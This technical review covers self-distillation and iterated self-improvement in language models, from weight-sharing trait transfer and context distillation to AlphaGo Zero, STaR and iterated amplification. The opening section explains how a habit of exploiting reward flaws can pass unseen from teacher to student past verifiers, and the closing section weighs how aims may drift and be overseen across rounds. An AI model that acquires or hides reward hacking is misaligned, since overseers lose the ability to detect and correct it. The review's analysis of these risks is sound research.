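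A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let $\theta_0$ be the common starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after a small amount of training. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

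$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, such as one that is low when the model praises owls, a small step by the student also lowers that loss unless the overlap is exactly zero.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both set to 0. The model's output on numbers is $a + b$ and its preference for owls is $b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls sets $b$ to 1, which also changes its number output to 1. Training the student only to match this number output, with a step size of 0.5, moves both of its weights to 0.5, giving it half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the preference for owls were $-b$ instead, the same training on numbers would lower the student's preference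 to $-0.5$.

The argument covers one small step, but real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of exact outputs. The experiments suggest that the effect still occurs under these conditions.

Chains of models that teach their successors often meet the condition of shared weights, because developers usually start each new student from the previous model or from the same base model. If one generation picks up a bad habit, such as exploiting flaws in its reward, the next could acquire it by training on the teacher's correct answers to unrelated questions. Checking those answers with a verifier wouldn't catch this, so developers would also have to test the teacher's behaviour before using its outputs. Cloud and colleagues studied only single transfers from teacher to student, so their results don't show whether a trait would grow or fade over many generations. Starting each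 student from new random weights, as Furlanello and colleagues did, should largely block the effect, but for a large language model this means repeating all of pretraining.

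## A model taught by itself with extra information

Plain self-distillation adds no information to the original labels, so its gains eventually stop. One way to add information is to give the teacher something the student doesn't see. Suppose a language model gets a chemistry question wrong, but answers correctly when its prompt also contains a worked solution. The model with the solution in its prompt can then act as the teacher, and the same model without it as the student. Researchers call the extra text privileged context. It may be a demonstration, a reference solution, an error message or a document. Training is meant to make the model answer just as well without it.

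The idea began as context distillation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used a long prompt of sample conversations to make a model more helpful and honest, then trained the model to behave the same way without the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended this to instructions and step-by-step working. The teacher could work through a long addition on a scratchpad, while the student learned to give the sum directly. This early work mostly used a fixed prompt and trained on text the teacher had written. In 2026, several groups instead chose new context for every question and trained on the student's own text.

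### A reward for every token

For each question $x$, the student writes an answer $y$. The program then runs the same answer through the model again with the context $c$ added to the prompt, and compares the two probabilities of each token. The loss is the reverse KL divergence, as in on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher:

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})} \right]$$

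The program treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise, training could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the context. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the expected sum of the per-token reward that Thinking Machines Lab used:

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.2, and the teacher gives the same token 0.6. The reward is $\log 3 = 1.10$, and training makes the token more likely. If the student instead writes a token to which it gave 0.4 and the teacher gives 0.1, the reward is $\log 0.25 = -1.39$, and training makes the token less likely. If there is only one other possible token, with a probability of 0.4 from the student and 0.3 from the teacher, the student's average reward is −0.45. The average is never above zero, and it equals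 zero when the two distributions match. The reward therefore measures agreement with the teacher, and helps only if the teacher is right more often than the student.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, explain when it makes sense to treat this ratio as a reward. If reinforcement learning penalises moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$ with strength $\beta$, the best next policy is

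$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y,x)/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(y,x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

$\pi^*$ is usually unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model behaves roughly like $\pi^*$ when its prompt includes a demonstration, so they can use the log-ratio as the reward. They tested this assumption on a task that required choosing the right software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 percent of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with the matching one. Its answers with the demonstration also stayed fairly close to its usual ones. Their KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

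### Learning a new task without losing old ones

Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations often damages a model's other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), with baselines by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on three new tasks, then testing it on six established benchmarks of general ability. One baseline was ordinary fine-tuning followed by Thinking Machines Lab's repair step, in which the original model acts as teacher.

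| Training | Science: new task | Science: old benchmarks | Tool use: new task | Tool use: old benchmarks | Medicine: new task | Medicine: old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 65.5% | 42.9% | 65.5% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 35.6% | 62.6% |
| SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

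SDFT learned more and forgot less on all three tasks, but it still did some damage that doesn't show up in the averages. After the science training, the score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 percent with SDFT, compared with 35.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. When one model learned the three tasks in turn, SDFT kept the earlier skills, while ordinary fine-tuning lost them as soon as the next task began.

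Training on the student's own text seems essential. When the student instead imitated answers that the same teacher had written in advance, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with SDFT.

The method can also add facts. The researchers took Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. SDFT got 89 percent of new questions fully right, ordinary fine-tuning 80 percent, and further pretraining on the articles only 9 percent. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98 percent and fine-tuning 80. The teacher's context included both the article and a written answer, and the direct score fell to 75 percent when it had only the article. Much of the useful information therefore came from GPT-5's answers. (The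 science demonstrations came from GPT-4o, so these experiments had help from a stronger model, if not its probabilities.)

SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. Students also learned phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, although they were not given any text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

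*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of self-distillation on the same 7-billion-weight model and found smaller gains from SDFT than Shenfeld's group had. SDFT raised the average over six benchmarks by 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of SDFT's gain came from tool use, which rose by 11.7 points, while commonsense questions and one of the two coding tests got slightly worse. A combination of five techniques, including a check that teachers with different contexts agree, raised the average by 5.4 points. Jin's group trained LoRA updates and Shenfeld's trained all the weights, which may explain part of the difference between their SDFT results.

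### Error messages in place of demonstrations

Many tasks come without demonstrations but provide feedback on failed attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), a method that puts this feedback in the teacher's prompt. The prompt can include an error message and, if another attempt at the same question succeeded, that attempt as a sample solution. With GRPO, the usual alternative, the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail.

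In one example, the student had to write a function returning the numbers from 1 to n, and its code included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model gave a much lower probability to the part of the code that set the end of the range, while the probabilities for the rest of the code were almost unchanged. The log-ratio therefore showed where the mistake was, even though the model hadn't been given a corrected program.

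The main test used Qwen3-8B and 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The untrained model solved 27.9 percent, GRPO reached 41.2 percent and SDPO 48.8 percent. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training and scoring used the same problems, with half of the software tests held back for scoring, so the comparison is fair, but the scores don't show how the model would do on new problems. On science questions and tool use, which do have separate test questions, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent. The feedback on these tasks was only right or wrong, so SDPO used successful attempts as its context. GRPO scored higher in three of the ten combinations of model and task.

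SDPO's student also overtook its first teacher. Before training, the model solved 42.5 percent of the programming problems when it had feedback on an earlier attempt. By step 60, it solved 48.3 percent without any. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to the teacher improving along with the student, since the two share weights. They also tested other ways of updating the teacher:

| Teacher's weights | Best accuracy of the student |
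|---|---|
| The student's current weights | 36.1% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% |
| A slow moving average of the student's weights | 49.3% |
| The initial teacher blended with the current student | 50.6% |

The first version eventually diverged, and SDFT was unstable in the same setting, presumably because random changes in each model carried over to the other. The other three rows come close to testing improver gain, because all three runs start from the same model and use the same method, but only two have a teacher that gets better. Training with a frozen teacher adds about 21 points to the untrained model's score. A teacher that gets better adds another 0.5 to 1.8 points, with standard errors of up to 0.9, so almost all the improvement came from the feedback. A student can surpass a frozen teacher because every new attempt brings new feedback, and the student's weights retain something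 from all of it.

The researchers also applied SDPO to one very hard problem at a time, updating the model's weights after each failed attempt. This form of test-time training can start before the first success. SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as either repeated sampling or keeping all the feedback in one long conversation.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

SDPO still needs a verifier, in this case a set of software tests. GATES, by Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026), uses no labels or grader during training. The teacher gets a mathematical document and a question based on it, while the student gets only the question. The teacher can still be wrong, so the program samples eight answers from it and trains on the question only if at least four agree. It then discards solutions that reached a different answer or mention the document.

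After Qwen3-4B-Base trained in this way on 551 questions, its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 46.0 to 62.0 percent. Its average on public mathematics benchmarks, with a majority vote over eight answers, rose from 20.2 to 35.4 percent. Without the agreement rule, it scored 54.0 percent on the held-out questions and 31.1 percent on the benchmarks.

The test used only 50 held-out questions, so the rise from 46 to 62 percent means eight more correct answers, four of which depended on the agreement rule. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the questions and supplied the answers for scoring. Stein and colleagues also note that the trained student more reliably ended its solutions with an answer the program could read. The model had never been trained to follow instructions, so this may account for part of the gain.

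Two runs without distillation, which only rewarded the student for matching the majority answer, averaged 21.3 and 33.2 percent on the public benchmarks. The second average is close to that of GATES, which leaves some doubt about how much the distillation itself contributed. Unlike in SDFT, most of the benefit came from imitating the teacher's solutions. With more weight on scoring the student's own text, held-out accuracy was only 48.0 percent.

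Agreement can also mislead, since a model may make the same mistake eight times. This risk seems to matter more when the model writes its own questions, which would remove the larger model from training. In a preliminary test of this, the standard version of GATES averaged only 29.8 percent on the public benchmarks. Adding a reward for matching the majority answer raised the best result to 38.3 percent.

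### What to put in the teacher's prompt

Comments on the student's own work may be better context for a teacher than a full reference solution. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems, giving the teacher either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt. The critique, which included corrections, came from QwQ-32B, a larger model that had the reference solution. Average accuracy over 12 attempts per problem was 35.83 percent with the critique, 30.56 percent with the solution and 19.72 percent with GRPO.

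The rewards for individual tokens suggest why the critique was 5.27 points better. A reference solution usually differs from the student's in approach or notation. A teacher with that solution in its prompt gives low probabilities to the student's wording even where the mathematics is right, so correct steps get negative rewards too. The critique repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong one, so the rewards were positive up to the mistake and sharply negative just after it. Replacing the correct steps with "This step is correct" did not work, because the teacher's prompt then lacked the student's wording.

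Hübotter and colleagues found that adding the student's entire failed attempt to the teacher's context lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 44.5 percent, because the teacher then tended to repeat that attempt. The two results are compatible if copying helps only up to the first mistake. However, the critique's advantage needs a larger test. Kara and Ersoy tested on 30 problems and used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure.

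*How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (Yu and Gorlla, 2026), a study of financial reasoning, casts doubt on whether the content of a hint matters at all. Yu and Gorlla had GPT-OSS-20B use the correct answer to find the first wrong step in each of its own failed solutions. They cut each solution off just before that step and gave the teacher a hint about the error. One hint explained that a deduction for empty flats applies only to rent from the flats, not to income from parking and laundry. The student then wrote 100 tokens from the cut, and the teacher scored them.

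| Teacher's context | Accuracy on 238 hard problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 69.16% |
| Full reference solution | 70.42% |
| Hint written by the model itself | 72.19% |
| Hint written by a model six times as large | 72.19% |
| "Your mistake is conceptual" | 72.52% |

The vague hint did as well as the specific ones. Yu and Gorlla suspect that the benefit comes from training at the right place in the solution, and that the model had already learned the financial conventions but failed to apply them. The results are inconclusive, however. The model's own hints improved accuracy by about three points, the confidence intervals overlap with those of the untrained model, and each pass through the data trained on only about 25 problems. Even the vague hint showed the teacher that an error had occurred at this step. Training with solutions cut at random places would test their explanation more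 directly.

### Solutions out of the student's reach

Yu and Gorlla also point out that because the teacher is a copy of the student, a hint can bring out only what the model can already do with that hint. Updating the teacher raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The limit is lower for small models because they make poor use of context. SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but was four points ahead with 7 billion and seven points ahead with 14 billion. SDPO likewise did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

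A correct solution can also be bad training data. With the answer in its prompt, a model may write a step that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer, or even mention the hint. If the teacher gives such a step a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.001, its reward is $\log 700 = 6.55$. But the student would write it only once in a thousand attempts, so it adds 0.0066 to the average reward, compared with 0.22 for the first token in the earlier example. On-policy training therefore almost never teaches the step. Imitating the teacher's text does teach it, so the student learns to write a step it can't justify.

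*Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by restricting the teacher to tokens the student gives a probability above 0.02. The teacher can still steer the solution, but only through steps the student might have taken. For example, if the teacher's probabilities for three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.001, 0.3 and 0.5, the rule removes the first token and rescales the teacher's probabilities for the other two to 0.67 and 0.33.

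The researchers started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning, and collected 197 problems that it had failed 64 times each. An unrestricted teacher with hints solved 92.9 percent of these problems in 16 attempts each, while the restricted teacher solved only 32.0 percent. The unrestricted solutions contained about 25 giveaway phrases each, such as references to the hint, while the restricted ones contained almost none. Most of the unrestricted teacher's success therefore seems to have depended on information the student wouldn't have. The restricted method solved 147 of the 197 problems by diagnosing each new failure and trying again for up to four rounds.

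The model then trained on these solutions and went back to reinforcement learning. Its average on three recent mathematics contests reached 66.8 percent, compared with 61.9 percent for continued reinforcement learning alone. Training on solutions written with the answer visible reached only 62.0 percent, even though those solutions covered all 197 problems. On-policy self-distillation with full reference solutions reached 64.1 percent, but its performance soon declined. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they probably overstate every method's performance somewhat. The restricted method also still needed reference solutions to write its hints, and a quarter of the problems remained unsolved.

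### Networks that write the update in one pass

All these methods run gradient descent again for each new task or document. A hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network, can replace that training with a single forward pass. This is where the two methods of this report meet. An outer loop trains a hypernetwork $H_\omega$ on many documents $d$, and for each one the hypernetwork writes a LoRA update. The teacher is the original model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the same model with the update and no document:

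$$\min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{d,\,x} \left[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, x)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H_\omega(d)}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

The outer loop updates only $\omega$, and the inner loop is a single run of $H_\omega$. LoRA makes this practical because the hypernetwork has to output far fewer numbers.

Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI developed two systems of this kind. *Text-to-LoRA* (2025) generates a LoRA update from a short description of a task, such as solving school arithmetic problems. When they trained the hypernetwork to reproduce existing LoRA updates, it failed on unfamiliar tasks. It did better when they trained it on how well the adapted model performed on several hundred tasks. The resulting updates beat a single LoRA trained on all those tasks, but not LoRAs trained specifically for each test. This version learned from labelled examples, so it is meta-learning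 without a teacher.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) adds the teacher and applies context distillation to whole documents. Its hypernetwork reads a document once, and the model can then answer questions about it without keeping the text in its prompt. In a test of finding one fact hidden in a long text, the method was almost perfectly accurate on texts more than four times as long as the model could normally read. On more realistic questions, it outperformed ordinary context distillation when computation was limited, and it used much less memory.

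A hypernetwork is fast because it moves computation into the outer loop, so it is worth training only if people use it on many documents. It writes updates for one base model, and like any meta-learned procedure, it may fail on documents unlike those in its training. Each update adds information from a new document to the language model, but the hypernetwork doesn't get better at writing updates, because its parameters $\omega$ stay fixed until someone runs the outer loop again.

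## AlphaGo Zero and its successors: search, then distillation

A teacher can also do better than its student because it has more time to compute. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, the student was a neural network and the teacher was the same network combined with a search through possible moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network from random weights, without any human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

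### One move in AlphaGo Zero

For any board position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the player to move will win. The search builds a tree of possible continuations over 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows moves down the tree to a new position, gets the network's outputs for it, and adds its value to the running averages of the moves that led there. At each branch, it takes the move with the highest

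$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the probability the network gives it, $N$ counts visits and $k$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose that after 100 simulations, move A has a probability of 0.2, 20 visits and an average value of 0.3, while move B has 0.5, 50 visits and 0.1. With $k = 1$, A scores 0.395 and B scores 0.198, so the next simulation tries A even though the network gave B a higher probability.

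If A ends up with 960 of the 1,600 visits, the new target for A is 0.6. The network trains on such targets, and on the results of the games, by lowering the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term compares the value with the final result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network gave the position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.81. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities $\pi$ and the network's probabilities $p$, the same loss as in ordinary distillation. Its gradient with respect to A's logit is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$, so training makes A more likely. The last term keeps the weights small. Once the network gives A a probability near 0.6, the next search from such a position starts with that probability and can use more of its simulations on the moves that follow A.

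For the first 30 moves of a game, the targets equal the visit shares. After that, the target assigns all the probability to the most visited move. During self-play, the program adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates as very unlikely. Every 1,000 training steps, the newest network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it in generating training games only if it wins more than 55 percent.

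### Strength with and without search

After a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games with a larger network, Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also learned from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
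| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network alone, choosing its most likely move with no lookahead, was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 GPUs. Training had therefore put much of what the search found into the weights. But search still added 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo scale holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

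In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Three hours in, it played like a human beginner, concentrating on capturing stones. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once. It learned ladders, which are long forced captures, surprisingly late, although people learn them in their first lessons. A network of the same design trained on expert games predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

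AlphaGo Zero's learning procedure, including its search algorithm, loss and update rule, stayed the same throughout a run, though the researchers tuned the search settings beforehand and again before the longer run. The training targets improved only because the network guiding the search improved, and training on those targets improved the network further.

Because the rules of Go are fixed, AlphaGo Zero could simulate any move exactly and score any finished game without error. If the network overrated a kind of position, the search would too, but losing games from such positions would eventually correct the error. Self-play also kept supplying new positions and an opponent of the right strength.

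### Sampling and filtering in language models

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently proposed the same loop in 2017 and called it expert iteration. A slow expert improves on the choices of a fast apprentice, the apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the better apprentice makes the expert stronger. Language models can use a much cruder expert, which samples some answers and discards the wrong ones.

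*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It started with a large set of questions with answers, but only about ten examples of written reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question, and the program kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. The program then fine-tuned the original model on this text, used the result to attempt the questions again, and repeated this until accuracy levelled off.

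Questions that the model never solves add no training data, so this loop eventually stalls. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on that reasoning. This is an early use of privileged context.

After training with STaR, GPT-J scored 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. It scored 60.0 percent when fine-tuned to answer directly, and a model 30 times as large scored 73.0 percent with that same fine-tuning. On addition problems with up to five digits, GPT-J reached an overall accuracy of 89.5 percent after 16 rounds of STaR. Its accuracy on two-digit sums had started below 1 percent.

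ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested on Google's larger PaLM 2 models, samples many solutions per problem where STaR takes only the model's single most likely one. Each round maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $D_i$ holds the solutions sampled in round $i$, and the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Since wrong solutions drop out of the sum, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct ones. As in STaR, every round restarts from the base model, which Singh and colleagues found did about as well on the trained task as continuing from the previous round, and much better on other tasks.

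On competition mathematics and programming, training a model on its own filtered solutions worked better than training it on human-written ones, and larger models gained more. But the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a few thousand training problems. Go doesn't have this limit because every game produces new positions.

The verifier is also weaker than in Go, because it checks only the final answer. On a question with five options, bad reasoning reaches the right answer by luck a fifth of the time. Singh and colleagues dropped STaR's hints because the hints produced many more solutions with faulty reasoning but a correct answer. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR also often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

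### Why more rounds can make the model worse

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, ran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. With both methods, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, first rose and then declined. The researchers' own method, HSIR, kept improving, though by less each time. Their separate results for the first three rounds give exact figures:

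| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.1% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| ReST-EM | 38.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| HSIR | 38.1% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 46.6% |

The test has 1,273 questions, so a change of about a point between rounds could be due to chance. The five-round result comes from one small model on one dataset. A likely cause of the decline is that easy questions produce most of the correct solutions and so dominate the training data. Even Qwen2.5-7B found no correct solution in ten attempts for more than 500 questions. Many of the correct solutions were repetitive, and training on the most repetitive ones made the model less accurate and wordier.

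HSIR gets more data on hard questions by reusing failed attempts. If an attempt reaches the right answer partway through but ends with a different one, HSIR cuts the text at the right answer, has the model continue from there five times, and keeps the correct results. It also uses the model's internal activations to measure how repetitive each solution is, and drops the most repetitive ones. After one round, reusing failures alone gave 44.5 percent and filtering alone gave 42.7 percent, so the extra solutions to hard questions seem to matter more than the filtering.

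For nearly 70 percent of the questions the model never answered correctly, at least one failed attempt mentioned the right answer. This is weak evidence of hidden ability, because MedQA has four options per question and a model that wavers between them will often name the right one by accident. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the model writes "perhaps the answer is D" and then settles on C. HSIR keeps the text up to the mention of D, although it contains no good argument for D.

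HSIR also used a stronger model. Before the first round, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. With these examples, one round of HSIR raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 49.0 to 55.7 percent. When the model wrote the starting examples itself, guided by three from DeepSeek-R1, HSIR raised its score only from 48.7 to 50.2 percent.

### A theory of when the loop improves

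Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, prove conditions under which this kind of training should work. They assume an exact verifier, a finite set of models that training can choose from, and that one of these models fits the filtered data perfectly. They also assume that few questions are far harder than average: for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of them, the model's chance of a correct answer is at least a fixed share of its average accuracy. If the accuracy before a round is $x$, then with high probability the accuracy afterwards is at least

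$$F(x) \approx 1 - \gamma - \frac{K}{\sqrt{x}}$$

The constant $K$ shrinks as the number of questions per round grows. The approximation leaves out a small correction for sampling error. The guarantee improves as $x$ increases because a better model produces more answers that pass the verifier, which gives it more data for the next round.

With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $K = 0.2$, a model that starts at 30 percent is guaranteed at least 58 percent after one round, 69 after two and 71 after three, and the guarantee levels off just above 71 percent. A model that starts at 4 percent gets no guarantee, because the formula gives a negative number. For a model that starts at 80 percent, the formula gives only 73. Four times as many questions would halve $K$ and raise the level where the guarantee levels off to 84 percent. These are lower bounds, so a real model may do better, and a rising bound doesn't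 prove that accuracy rises in every round.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, three rounds raised Qwen3-32B from 38.6 to 43.8 percent, but Llama-3.2-1B fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. On an easier set, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9 to 96.7 percent. Qwen3-8B got worse on GSM8K with 600 questions per round but improved with 2,400.

However, the GSM8K scores are strangely low. Qwen2.5-7B started at 18.1 percent here, while Zhong and colleagues measured 83.9 percent for the same model after their initial fine-tuning. The set-up probably restricted how the models answered, and some of the gain may come from adapting to that restriction.

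Liu and colleagues also compare training that moves from easy questions to hard ones with training on a fixed mixture of all difficulties. They prove that the easy-to-hard curriculum has a better guarantee if there are enough questions, the starting model is good enough and the steps in difficulty are moderate. The order hardly matters if the steps are tiny, and if they are large, practice on one level doesn't prepare the model well enough for the next. In tests with Qwen3-8B on ten kinds of mathematics problem, a strict easy-to-hard order did worse than the mixture on four. On nine of the ten, the best result came from a partial curriculum that kept some questions of every difficulty in each round.

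### New ability or better odds

With unlimited samples, one round of filtering and training on a question would remove the wrong answers and raise the probabilities of the right ones proportionally. If the only two correct solutions had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, those would become two thirds and one third. This step creates no solution that the model could not already have written, so it is unclear whether such training adds any ability.

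Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model averages 16 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

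Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which also samples answers and reinforces the correct ones. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at large $k$ in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger teacher did widen that range.

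One reply is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models still outperformed the starting models. Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. It then solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and pass@k fell on some mathematics tasks, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

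A model can fail every attempt at a problem and still be capable of solving it. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, it has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Liu and colleagues point out that a language model can in principle assign some probability to any reasonable text, including a correct solution. In that sense training never adds a solution, and the dispute is partly about how unlikely a solution must be before making it likely counts as a new ability.

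AlphaGo Zero suggests that the strict reading is too strict. Its random starting network could also have played any winning game by chance, but that doesn't mean it already knew how to play Go. Small improvements added up because each round's network produced new positions and better targets. Similarly, practice on solved problems can help a language model solve harder ones, because it uses the same weights for all problems. Filtering a fixed set of problems provides much less new training material for this process than self-play does.

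Indirect evidence from 2026 suggests that narrowing occurs and depends on the training data. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with IRPO, an older method that learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions. From the first round to the third, its GSM8K score rose only from 91.4 to 91.9 percent, while its score on the medical questions fell from 52.6 to 41.3 percent. With HSIR's data, the medical score stayed at about 53.5 percent. The stalled model in *Steer, Don't Tell* started improving again with hints based on reference solutions, which its own sampling had not supplied.

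### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed iterated distillation and amplification, which uses the same loop for tasks that have no verifier, such as judging a policy proposal, while keeping a model's aims close to those of its trainers. He compared the idea with AlphaGo Zero in a 2017 essay. In the amplification step, a person takes the place of the search, splitting a hard question into easier ones, giving these to copies of the current model, and combining the answers. Distillation then trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person works with copies of the new model in the next round.

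For example, a person who is asked whether a city should build a tram line might have one copy estimate the cost, another the number of passengers and a third the effect on traffic. The next model learns to answer the whole question at once, so in the following round its copies can answer questions of that size as parts of a larger one. The hope is that if the person has good aims and the copies only help, the team will have good aims too, and a model that imitates the team faithfully will inherit them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the loop on simple algorithmic problems in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. The trained model solved them without access to the correct answers, but a program stood in for the person, so the experiment provides little evidence about human aims.

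The main objection to iterated amplification is that errors accumulate. No student copies its teacher perfectly, and each student helps to teach the next. If every round had a 1 percent chance of corrupting the model's aims, they would have a 61 percent chance of remaining intact after 50 rounds. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine who won each game, however wrong the network was. Iterated amplification has no such outside check because it is meant for questions that lack one.

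Christiano replies that each new model is overseen by a stronger system, made up of the person and many copies of the previous model. They can inspect the new model's answers, search for inputs on which it behaves badly and retrain it before the next round, provided that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Redundancy can also help. If three copies each make mistakes 1 percent of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time.

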